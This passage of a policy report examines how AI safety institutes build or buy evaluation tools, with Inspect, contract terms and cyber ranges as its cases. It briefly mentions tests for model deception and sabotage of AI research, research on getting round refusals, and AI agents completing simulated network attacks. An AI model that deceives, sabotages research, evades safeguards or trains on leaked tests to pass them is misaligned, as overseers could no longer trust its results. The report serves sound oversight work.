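| Final judgement | High: it draws on state secrets and on how much risk ministers accept | High: the science is young | Every test | Very hard: nobody may ever learn whether it was right |

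Elicitation and the final judgement are the riskiest parts to buy, mainly because of the last column. Hold-up is a less lasting danger than poor work. A contractor who has learned how to get the most out of one model has some power over the buyer, but that advantage may disappear with the next model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months. Poor work can continue from one model to the next, because a contractor on a fixed price saves money by trying fewer prompts and building less scaffolding, and the government receives a reassuringly low score. This is the quality-damaging cost cut in Hart and colleagues' model, except that here the buyer may not notice it.

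AISI says it routinely changes its approach to testing, so a detailed contract for elicitation would be hard to write. An institute would probably have to pay by the day, as American cities do with their lawyers, and supervise the work closely.

Human baselines and grading are much safer to buy. Ghanem says that commissioning new challenges naturally means paying for baselines, since no competition players have tried them. But checking an automatic grader still takes the right people, such as speakers of the language being tested. The international network of safety institutes found in a 2025 exercise that automatic judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that no Indian institute belonged to the network, and that Kenya's institute, which had Kiswahili speakers, did not control the grading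 tools.

Kenya's experience also shows that buying infrastructure can be risky even when it is standard. In that exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published records do not show it running any models. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, funding or model access had at most partial independence. Only two teams had high independence, and both also controlled their resources.

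This result is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It is still a useful warning for a small institute. One of the two highly independent teams used its university's hardware and some rented cloud computing, with no outside funding, so a team can control its infrastructure without building or owning all of it.

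### Should the same organisation test and judge?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. AISI generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR was analysing evidence, mostly from others, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris thinks the skills are so different that it isn't obvious any organisation should do both. Someone good at breaking into a company's network, for example, gains little by working for whoever writes the overall risk assessment.

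Shlegeris also expects AI companies to produce most of the relevant facts once the risks become serious. An outside analyst would then be several steps away from any particular test and would need to be good at weighing arguments and spotting what is missing.

Kalkar and colleagues want a separation for a different reason, to prevent conflicts of interest. They discuss independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. They want these bodies' findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts and insurers to decide the consequences. Lawmakers and standards bodies would write the rules but not run the tests, and another body would license the testers and inspect their work.

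The case for separating the people who judge a test from those who build it is stronger on conflicts of interest than on skills. An institute's staff who have spent months on a test have a reason to defend it, and a separate judge can ask whether it was worth running. But Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. Suppose a contractor spends forty hours trying to get a model to complete tasks on a cyber range and reports that it failed them all. A judge who has never done this kind of work would struggle to know whether forty hours was a lot. In 1962, David Bell worried about the same loss of skill in American defence laboratories.

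A government can reasonably get most of its evidence from others, but the people who judge that evidence should run some tests themselves. Stein and colleagues similarly advise safety institutes to build expertise by doing audits. Separate teams could do the testing and the judging, which would keep some of the benefit of a fresh opinion.

### The case for mostly private auditing

Some researchers would move more of the work out of government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". The audits would cover a whole company, including its security, its management and the models it uses only internally. Outside experts would see confidential information and publish conclusions that the public could rely on.

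Their main reason is that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as models change. They also worry about concentrating power over AI oversight in any one institution. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, would do much of the supervision.

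The worry about power has become more convincing since the paper came out in January 2026, now that the White House has asked companies to delay AISI's access to new models. The argument about capacity is weaker, partly because the paper itself reports that the British and American institutes found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Governments can therefore do at least some of this work. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that would probably carry out private audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.

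Brundage and colleagues disagree with Stein and colleagues mainly about tests that require access to a model's internals. Both would let private auditors examine a company's management and security. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved when a test of a critical risk requires access to internals, while Brundage and colleagues propose private audits that would get more of that access as they became more rigorous. The choice between these approaches depends on whether governments can recruit the experts and whether private auditors can stay independent of the companies that hire them.

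Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds got past their auditors. This risk would be serious for AI auditors because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a compulsory fund whose administrator would choose the auditor.

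American states have started to write rules for private auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law, passed in September 2026, that lets the state formally recognise verification organisations but does not require AI developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. But there is not yet an agreed way to certify AI evaluators, or any body set up to do it. Until there is, a government that relies on private audits will have to assess the auditors itself, and it will need staff who can tell when an auditor has made only a weak effort to elicit a model's capabilities.

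## What have safety institutes built for themselves?

The evaluation framework is the part of a test that AISI is best known for building itself, although it is one of the safer parts to buy.

There was little to buy when AISI started. Apollo Research had written its own framework, and in 2026 AISI still described the supporting infrastructure as something every serious team develops from scratch. J.J. Allaire, an engineer who had worked on the open-source tools RStudio and Quarto, led the work on Inspect, which AISI released publicly on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described the release as a first for a state-backed body. Inspect's MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

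Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that testers could not collaborate well without a shared approach, and that AISI wanted to give something back to open-source AI projects. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) added that outsiders could check the methods, that more contributors would improve them faster, and that the institute would influence the standards other organisations followed. That influence matters because the institute can't compel anyone.

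### One small test

A test in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, has a dataset of questions with their expected answers, a solver that gets the model's answer, and a scorer that marks it. An early version of the documentation uses stories like those in the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one story, Jackson and Chloe are in a hall and some boots are in a bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning.

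1. Inspect reads the row from the dataset. The input is the story and question, and the target is "bathtub".
2. Three solvers run in turn. One tells the model to reason step by step, one sends the prompt and collects the reply, and one asks for a criticism of the reply and then a better answer.
3. The scorer gives the final reply and the target to a language model, which decides whether they agree. The reply may be a long paragraph, so simply matching text could give the wrong mark.
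4. Inspect repeats this for every row, calculates the accuracy, and saves a log that the tester can open to read individual replies.

The AI Security Institute's current documentation for *Inspect* lists built-in support for more than 20 model providers. To test another company's model, the tester changes the model name in the command.

Much of the elicitation happens in the solvers, so a tester who leaves out the step-by-step instruction may get a lower score from the same model. Testers also need to choose the grader carefully, because in this kind of scoring the model under test grades its own answers by default.

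A test of an agent has the same structure but is more complex. In the documentation's capture-the-flag example, the solver is a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command in a sandbox, reads the result and tries again. The model can submit up to three answers, and Inspect stops it after 30 messages. The scorer only checks whether the hidden text appears in the answer. The message limit saves money, but setting it too low will make a capable agent look weak.

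Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Inspect can repeat each question. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain how to choose the number of repeats. They run 100 questions ten times each and compare how much scores vary within and between questions. If the variance is 0.10 within questions and 0.15 between them, one attempt at each of 100 questions gives the average score a standard error of √((0.15 + 0.10)/100), or 5 percentage points. Five attempts per question reduce it to √((0.15 + 0.02)/100), or about 4.1 points, at five times the cost. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 3.9 points, so a tester who wants more precision should add questions.

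### Why others adopted it

Apollo Research faced a make-or-buy decision in 2024. It had already run tens of thousands of samples through its own framework, which suited its needs. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organization worried that a general tool would be more complicated and slower to gain new features, that moving its existing tests might take weeks, and that someone else would control the design.

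Apollo's three-month trial of Inspect settled most of these worries. Allaire's team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. The decision still depended partly on future work. Apollo expected Inspect to add the features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents, and expected AISI to maintain the software for at least a few years, which an open-source licence does not guarantee.

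METR built its own open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect. Some other governments also use Inspect and its sandboxing tools. By June 2026 AISI counted more than 240 contributors to the main package. Inspect Evals is the companion collection of ready-made tests. It had "dozens" of tests when Allaire introduced it in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, more than 90 by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026.

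The project depends on a few people more than its number of contributors suggests. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* page, with data from about September 2025, lists 1,613 proposed changes to the code. Allaire's two accounts made 655 of them and one other account made 345, so two people made 62%. About 150 other accounts made the rest. The count treats a spelling correction and a new sandbox as equal, but it still suggests that AISI would struggle if both main authors stopped.

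### What upkeep costs

Most of the tests in Inspect Evals began as research code written for a paper. Volunteers and paid engineers rewrite each one for Inspect and check that its results are within 5% of the original's. Abbas and colleagues say that larger gaps are fairly common, because papers often leave out details such as the exact model settings. Full runs can be expensive, so contributors often check only 10–20% of the questions or spend at most $100, which means they may miss rare problems. They also have to repeat manual checks whenever the code changes.

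Arcadia Impact, the London organisation where Abbas worked, maintained the collection under contract to AISI from January 2025 and had done about £110,000 of work by that autumn. It asked AISI to fund three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but AISI's budget was tight and the new contract had to include VAT, so staffing fell to 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000 for three months, a tiny fraction of the institute's budget. Arcadia Impact calculated that it would have only two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions on schedule.

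So it appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, and raised it. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 but thought a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Five AISI staff wrote statements supporting their contractor's appeal, which was for work that the institute's budget would not cover.

Too little maintenance was already causing problems for government testers. Six people at AISI and two at the US centre told Arcadia that some tests crashed and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly set up. Silent failures are more serious than crashes because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Sometimes an update to other software changed a test's behaviour without anybody noticing. These testers did not trust the code, so they ran their own checks, which duplicated work.

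### Who looks after it now

Several organisations now share the work, and AISI does only part of it.

| Part | Who develops or maintains it |
|---|---|
| Inspect, the framework | AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Inspect Evals, the ready-made tests | Generality Labs, a London non-profit |
| Sandboxes using Kubernetes, Amazon's EC2 and Proxmox | AISI |
| Scout, for analysing transcripts, Viz, for charts, and a sandbox using the cloud company Modal | Meridian Labs |
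| Docent, for searching and summarising agents' transcripts | Transluce |
| Petri, for testing models' behaviour | Meridian Labs, which took it over from Anthropic |

Meridian Labs is a non-profit that makes evaluation software, and by June 2026 AISI was describing Allaire, Inspect's chief author, as its founder. AISI built Inspect with its own staff but now shares the work with Meridian. A government that builds its own tool may therefore end up partly relying on a supplier again once the people who made it move on. Here the supplier has little power over the code. The repository is in a government account, still named after a business department abolished in 2023. The licence lets AISI carry on alone, but it does not give AISI the main authors' years of experience.

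Philanthropists have in effect been subsidising software that governments use to test AI. AISI paid for the development and upkeep of Inspect Evals, but Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers, and Manifund's donors filled a funding gap in 2025. One contributor with a grant through Manifund worked on Inspect for seven months instead of the planned two and got 56 changes accepted across its packages.

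The AI developer Anthropic built Petri, which uses one AI model to play out scenarios with the model under test and another to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Although AISI could have written such a tool itself, it made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. After that, in 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral.

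This arrangement also creates a security problem. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, usually on a machine that holds the keys to the tester's model accounts. Testers normally install it from the Python Package Index, a public software library that lists both Inspect and Inspect Evals under Allaire's personal account. An attacker who took over that account could send malicious code to any institute that installed updates without checking them. An institute can reduce the risk by reviewing each version before using it, but the staff time this takes offsets some of the saving from free software.

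Generality Labs now accepts code for inspect-evals only from people it has approved in advance, according to the AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released in September. Others can report a fault and upload logs to demonstrate it, or keep a test elsewhere and list it in a public register. The maintainers have less code to review, and fewer strangers can put code into a package that governments run, but volunteers who used to do some of the work may find it harder to help.

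### What the Americans built

The US centre has borrowed some of AISI's work. Michael Schmatz, an AISI engineer, said in his statement for Arcadia Impact that the centre had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the public copy in Inspect Evals. Adapting existing tests takes little work, but the centre also inherits any mistakes in them.

NIST's largest new testing project, the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), belongs to its Information Technology Laboratory, not to the centre. It began in July 2026. Organisations give NIST an original dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models without ever seeing the questions, so they cannot train on them. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores. The data providers learn how well leading models handle their problem, and the developers learn how their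 models compare with those of competitors.

AITE could provide a central, trusted way to run models on private tests, which Inspect Evals cannot. Abbas and colleagues wanted one because each research group had its own rules for access and the maintainers often could not get results. A government laboratory is a natural host because it doesn't sell models and can keep data for decades.

The programme is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of which tests whether a model is dangerous. NIST (2026) plans four phases and eventually hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive but unclassified data, but it sets no dates because progress depends on its capacity and on how many organisations join. Participation is voluntary, so a developer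 that expects an embarrassing score can stay out.

NIST is also writing instructions for people who want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method that helps an organisation combine several tests into an assessment that suits its purposes.

### What the institutes share

AISI's *Engineering Playbook* is the fullest account of how an institute works. It explains how AISI evaluates models and links to the code AISI has published. A researcher can use one component, and a new institute can use all of it as a plan for "building their own AISI". AISI intends to keep updating it. The Playbook would save a new institute a lot of design work, but it does not supply computing or access to models, which Kenya's institute seems to have lacked in the network's 2025 exercise.

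The international network mostly shares methods and findings. It has published the practices its members agree on, and the British and American institutes have tested a model together. In May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practice and share research findings. These exchanges help members avoid each other's mistakes, but they don't fund the maintenance of shared tools.

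### Does giving the software away change the choice?

Copying software costs almost nothing, so it is wasteful for ten institutes to write ten frameworks, but it is hard to get someone to pay for a shared one. Suppose a framework costs £600,000 a year to maintain and saves each of ten institutes £100,000 a year. Together they gain £400,000 a year, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. If one of the ten is much larger and saves £700,000, it will pay the whole bill and the other nine will benefit for free. This works until the large institute's budget falls. AISI is in roughly this position, and the shortage at Arcadia shows what can happen to the others when it pays less.

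Tools that one government pays for can also benefit other countries. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), from a European Commission site, suggested that tools like Inspect could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. If so, British taxpayers would be reducing companies' costs of complying with a law that does not apply in Britain.

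Art O'Cathain, an AISI engineer, said bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in developing Inspect itself. Unlike the public employees in Hart and colleagues' model, outside users have their own reasons to improve Inspect, and AISI doesn't have to negotiate a price for each improvement. But more users also mean more code to review and more faults to fix, which is why Arcadia's workload grew.

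Open release also weakens hold-up. Skills in Inspect are useful wherever people use it, and anyone can hire a new firm to maintain it, although a firm that already knows the code would have an advantage.

Private firms that want to sell a basic framework may lose out because they now have to compete with a free one. Apollo's switch suggests that the losses may be small, because its framework was an internal tool that it had never wanted to spend months extending. Other organisations have gained, including METR, which did not have to write the foundations of its platform, and companies such as Modal, which can sell computing to people who run Inspect tests. Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect on the market.

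A greater worry is that everyone will make the same mistake. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure and spread errors or biases to everyone who uses it. If two institutes get the same score from the same Inspect test, they may have confirmed each other's result, or they may share a faulty scorer, just as the NRC and a company would share any mistakes in a common reactor code. A second framework would be expensive, but institutes could at least write separate scorers for the most important results.

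The framework is much better suited to open release than the tests, so an institute still has to make or buy test content that it keeps private. AISI can use Inspect to make that content easier to replace, and it has asked suppliers of cyber ranges to make the ranges run on Inspect.

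## What have safety institutes bought, and on what terms?

AISI decided to use cyber ranges built from scratch, but its own staff did not do all the building. By the time Ghanem explained the decision in February 2025, the government had already chosen an outside company to design and build one.

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signs the contracts and publishes a notice about each one, usually giving the supplier, the price and a paragraph about the work. The ten contracts below total about £11.2 million. AISI has others, including the one under which Arcadia Impact maintained Inspect Evals.

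### Ten British contracts

| Supplier | Work | Value | Awarded | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests, safeguards analysis and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | January 2024 | None |
| Deloitte | Automated biology tests | £400,000 | July 2024 | Four bids |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund that pays for new evaluations | £2,300,000 | October 2024 | Approved list |
| Faculty | Threat models for attacks on AI safeguards | £298,630 | November 2024 | Tender |
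| SpecterOps | Cyber range: company network | £999,600 | January 2025 | Approved list |
| Hack The Box | Cyber range: critical infrastructure | £590,500 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deloitte | Chemistry tests and support for biology studies | £950,000 | February 2025 | Three bids |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy | £5,000,000 | July 2025 | 18 bids |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | October 2025 | None |
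| RAND Europe | Methods for monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 | 2025 or later | Not stated |

AISI was about two months old when it hired Pattern Labs without a competition. In April, before the contract ended, DSIT raised the price by exactly half (DSIT, 2024). A new institute in a hurry probably had few alternatives, and by April it had even fewer, because no other firm could have taken over the work in time. But the increase may have paid for extra work, since DSIT also changed the end date.

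Nearly two thirds of the £11.2 million went on two contracts that did not specify a finished product. The larger one made Rethink Priorities UK a general research partner. DSIT could not specify the research in detail before anyone had devised it, so it had to choose mainly on the quality of the bidder. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives quality 70% of the score, price 20% and social value 10%.

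Price matters little with those weights. Suppose one bidder asks for £4 million and another for £5 million, and the buyer uses the common formula that gives the cheapest bid full marks for price and the others marks in proportion. The cheaper bid gets 20 points for price and the other gets 16. The more expensive bidder can make up the difference by scoring six more marks out of 100 on quality. The low weight on price protects AISI from hiring whoever plans to skimp most, but not from skimping after the contract starts. DSIT had first estimated the contract at £2.5 million, half of what it awarded.

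The other large contract paid Smarter Society to run a fund for outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations" that AISI could use, and to support research on harmful requests that models refuse and on ways round the refusals. Coase's reasoning applies here, because finding dozens of small suppliers and agreeing terms with each is expensive, so it can be worth paying one organisation to do it.

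A fund puts a second organisation between AISI and the people writing the tests. A target for the number of tests also does not reward their quality. The shipyard that built the Astute submarines had a similar incentive when the Ministry of Defence paid it by the amount of pipe it installed. Smarter Society had just over five months to run the fund. DSIT published the notice in October 2025, a year after the award, so outsiders learned about the fund only after it had finished.

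Deloitte's contracts are closer to an ordinary purchase. The first, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), was for automated tests covering "the full range" of relevant chemical and biological abilities, a broad scope for £400,000. The second, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), is more precise. Deloitte writes questions and marking rubrics, finds experts to sit the tests as a human baseline, and has experts grade answers. It expected to subcontract some laboratory studies, which made up 9% of the work. AISI gives detailed guidance on each deliverable, so it keeps the risk model and buys the expert labour. Grading and human baselines are among the safer parts of an evaluation to buy.

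The original tender for that contract, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), estimated its value at £950,000, and Deloitte won it six months later at exactly that price. When bidders know the budget, they compete on how much work they will do for it. The contract runs for 12 months, and AISI and Deloitte can extend it by six months only if both agree.

Three or four firms bid for each of the Deloitte contracts, while 18 bid for the Rethink Priorities contract. This may be because few firms employ people who understand both dangerous chemistry and language models. But the Rethink Priorities contract was also worth several times more, which attracts bidders whatever the subject.

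AISI has also paid for advice on its judgement. It hired Faculty to improve its models of how attackers might get past an AI system's defences, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). DSIT hired RAND Europe to develop ways of spotting AI risks in critical infrastructure. SaferAI, a French non-profit, reviewed AISI's risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) gives only "technical reasons" for the lack of competition for that contract. Buying criticism of AISI's judgement is much less risky than buying the judgement itself, and at £63,543 SaferAI's contract was the cheapest of the ten.

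### What the range contracts require

The two cyber range contracts have the most detailed published terms. DSIT (2025) asked for a realistic company network in which an AI agent would have to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The notice lists the supplier as "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle. This is almost certainly the security company SpecterOps, because its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking it for designing and building ranges. DSIT's *Cyber Evaluations* sets the same terms for Hack The Box's range, which simulates critical national infrastructure.

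The range must work with Inspect, which mainly protects AISI from hold-up. If the range ran only on the supplier's own software, AISI would need that supplier for every new model and could expect the price to rise. With Inspect, AISI can run the range itself and ask a different company to build the next one. The requirement costs the supplier little because Inspect is free. The clause does not help AISI repair the simulated network, which only its builders may understand well.

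DSIT required suppliers to specify tasks for a model with scaffolding, but they did not have to build an agent, and AISI could provide the scaffolding. This lets AISI keep elicitation, one of the riskiest parts to buy, in-house.

The supplier also has to provide all the solutions and a solver, a program that completes each task. Otherwise AISI could not tell whether a model had failed because it was weak or because the range was broken. AISI can run the solver on delivery and again after any change to the software. Hart and colleagues worry about quality that neither side can prove to a court, and a solver lets anyone demonstrate one part of that quality. However, it proves only that a route exists, and that route could be one that no real attacker would find in a real company.

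An automated grader has to report in detail how far the model got, which makes repeated tests cheap. Using one also gives the supplier control of the marking, so a poorly built or lenient grader could make any model look good. AISI can check the grader fairly easily by confirming that the solver gets full marks and that a run that stops halfway does not.

The contract also covers human baselines and an estimate of the expertise each task needs, which help AISI judge whether the range is difficult. They are harder to trust than the solver because the supplier recruits the people and would like its range to seem hard. Slow participants make it seem harder, even if nobody intended that.

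DSIT's last condition is that nobody may try the tasks on "any model with logging". A company running a commercial model may keep a copy of any task sent to it. If that copy ended up in training data, later models could reproduce the answers, and a range that cost £999,600 would become useless for testing them. Williamson would call this a severe form of specificity, since the range's value depends on its secrecy and one leak can destroy it. AISI would also struggle to prove that a supplier had broken the rule, so it has to trust people who may use commercial models every day. SpecterOps has been a partner in OpenAI's cyber programme since June 2026 (SpecterOps, 2026).

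The ban on logging also prevents suppliers from trying the tasks on the strongest closed models, though they can still try them on open-weight models running on their own machines. So neither side can know before delivery how hard the range will be for the systems AISI most wants to test.

DSIT's published requirements do not specify how long the range should stay difficult or who should update it. The enterprise contract ran for seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025. That left little time for AISI to become dependent on the supplier, but the contract also ended long before AISI could find out how well the range separates strong models from weak ones.

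### How long does a bought range last?

AISI has published results for two ranges that it had by spring 2026, and matching them to these contracts takes some inference. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, which fits the SpecterOps contract. Cooling Tower involves operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment), which fits the Hack The Box contract. But AISI thanked SpecterOps for "ranges", in the plural, so SpecterOps may have built both.

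| Range | Builder | Results that AISI published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | SpecterOps | April: Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. May: a newer version solved it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Probably Hack The Box | April: Claude Mythos Preview did not solve it. May: the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | AISI and SpecterOps | December: GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

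If The Last Ones is the range from the 2025 contract, it lasted about a year before any model completed it. AISI had divided the attack, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours, into 32 steps, so it could measure models' progress before any of them finished. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. The contract's requirement for a detailed grader was therefore worthwhile.

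Cooling Tower went unsolved for a month longer than The Last Ones, partly by accident. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that surround the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. A month later, a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower, so AISI's range was out of date even without a new product from Anthropic.

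AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It then commissioned harder ones, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, then admitted that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

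Zero Energy is less useful than The Last Ones because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on it and the Astra models always did. AISI learned that the Astra models were far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how far GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded the level needed to pass. Time and cost give some indication. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

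Zero Energy also couldn't have met the terms of the 2025 contracts, because a supplier can only hand over a solver if it knows a way in, and Zero Energy has no planted route. Until the Astra models broke in, AISI could not be sure that a break-in was possible. If it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would not have known whether the model was too weak or the task was impossible. A more realistic range is therefore harder to check on delivery. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, despite five months of work and a review by the NCSC, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the range may have been a little easier than its designers intended.

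AISI's research on simpler tasks helps explain why buying difficult ones is so frustrating. It estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

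Suppose this trend applied to ranges. If *T* is the doubling time, *H* is the number of hours a range takes an expert and *h* is the number of hours' work that the best model can manage on delivery, then:

useful life = T × log₂(H/h)

A 20-hour range delivered when models can manage 2.5 hours would last for three doublings, or about 14 months at the faster rate and 24 months at the slower one. A 40-hour range might cost twice as much but would last only 4.7 months longer at the faster rate. DSIT's contract for the enterprise range ended 131 days (4.3 months) after the bidding deadline, which is almost enough time for one doubling at the faster rate.

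The formula is only a rough guide. AISI's trend comes from short, self-contained tasks, and AISI has too few ranges to calculate a trend for them. The short tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI has timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks.

AISI keeps those tasks usable by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and by using a simple scaffold. It allows 100 million tokens on its ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure. Restricting the models is a cheap way to extend the life of a test and compare models over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do, so anyone who needs to know the danger should look at the results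 without the limit.

Running these tests costs very little compared with buying a range. If the median run is a fair guide, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in model usage, whereas SpecterOps' first range cost DSIT almost £1 million. At that price, a range that stays useful for ten rounds of testing costs about £100,000 a round, while one that a model solves on first use costs almost £1 million for a single round.

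A range can be worth keeping after a model has beaten it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The Last Ones can therefore be used to test when open-weight models, which nobody can switch off, give attackers the same ability. AISI also plans to improve existing ranges and add active defences, which should cost less than building new ones.

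Chemistry and biology tests also go out of date. According to the same report, models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in the lab. The human baselines AISI bought from Deloitte can show that a model has overtaken the experts, but not how far ahead it is.

### Europe's six lots

The European Commission put most of its needs into one tender worth €9.08 million. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists the six parts, or lots:

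1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. Cyber attacks
3. Loss of control over AI systems
4. Harmful manipulation
5. Sociotechnical risks
6. Software and infrastructure for testing AI agents

Contractors on the first five lots have similar jobs. They organise workshops with the European AI Office to agree on risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They then write new tests and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also draft a standard procedure for assessing risk and regularly brief the Commission on new models and incidents. The Commission can order more complex work, such as a study of how much a model helps people.

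The AI Office's tender leaves more judgement to contractors than most of AISI's contracts do. A threshold determines which results are bad enough to act on, and AISI hoped in 2024 to define its own. The AI Office will take part in setting the European thresholds, but it will need confident staff to disagree with the contractors who draft the risk model, the tests, the thresholds and the reporting template. In 1962 David Bell worried that contractors' technical advice was becoming the government's technical decision, and the structure of the tender makes that possible here.

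The first winner is a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists the other members as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for engineering. The group has three years to do the work. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to provoke harmful behaviour from models.

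A consortium is a sensible response to the shortage of people with all the necessary skills. The Commission manages one contract, and FAR.AI coordinates the other five organisations. The Commission depends on FAR.AI to notice if one of them does poor work. The US Army depended on Boeing in the same way, but the Commission's arrangement is far smaller and uses different contractors for the other risks.

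The European Commission's tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: technical assistance for AI safety*, calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Like DSIT's rule on logging, this addresses the danger that developers will train their models to pass the tests, which the AI Act might give them a legal reason to do.

Private tests make it harder for developers to challenge a regulator's results. An American company that disagrees with the NRC about a reactor can usually get the NRC's codes and repeat the calculation, but a developer that disagrees with the Commission could not repeat a secret test. It would have to rely on the Commission's logs or persuade somebody to release part of the test, and the Commission would then need a new one. Keeping the tests secret also depends on the contractors' staff, who take what they have learned to their next client. SecureBio, for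 instance, also writes tests for the American government.

Splitting the tender by subject gives the Commission some protection, because a bad contractor on cyber attacks does not affect the tests for manipulation. Lot 6 is riskier because every other lot may come to rely on its software. Inspect already does much of what Lot 6 describes, so a bidder could presumably build on it, and the Commission would then pay mostly for cloud computing and methods.

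### Twenty months to write a chemistry test

The US centre has tried two arrangements. One is the Collaborative Research and Development Agreement it signed with Scale AI in February 2025. American law allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, expertise and equipment to such an agreement, but not money. The government therefore gets help without paying for it, but has little power to insist on a delivery date. DualChem, the first test from the partnership, appeared on 28 October 2026, 20 months after the signing.

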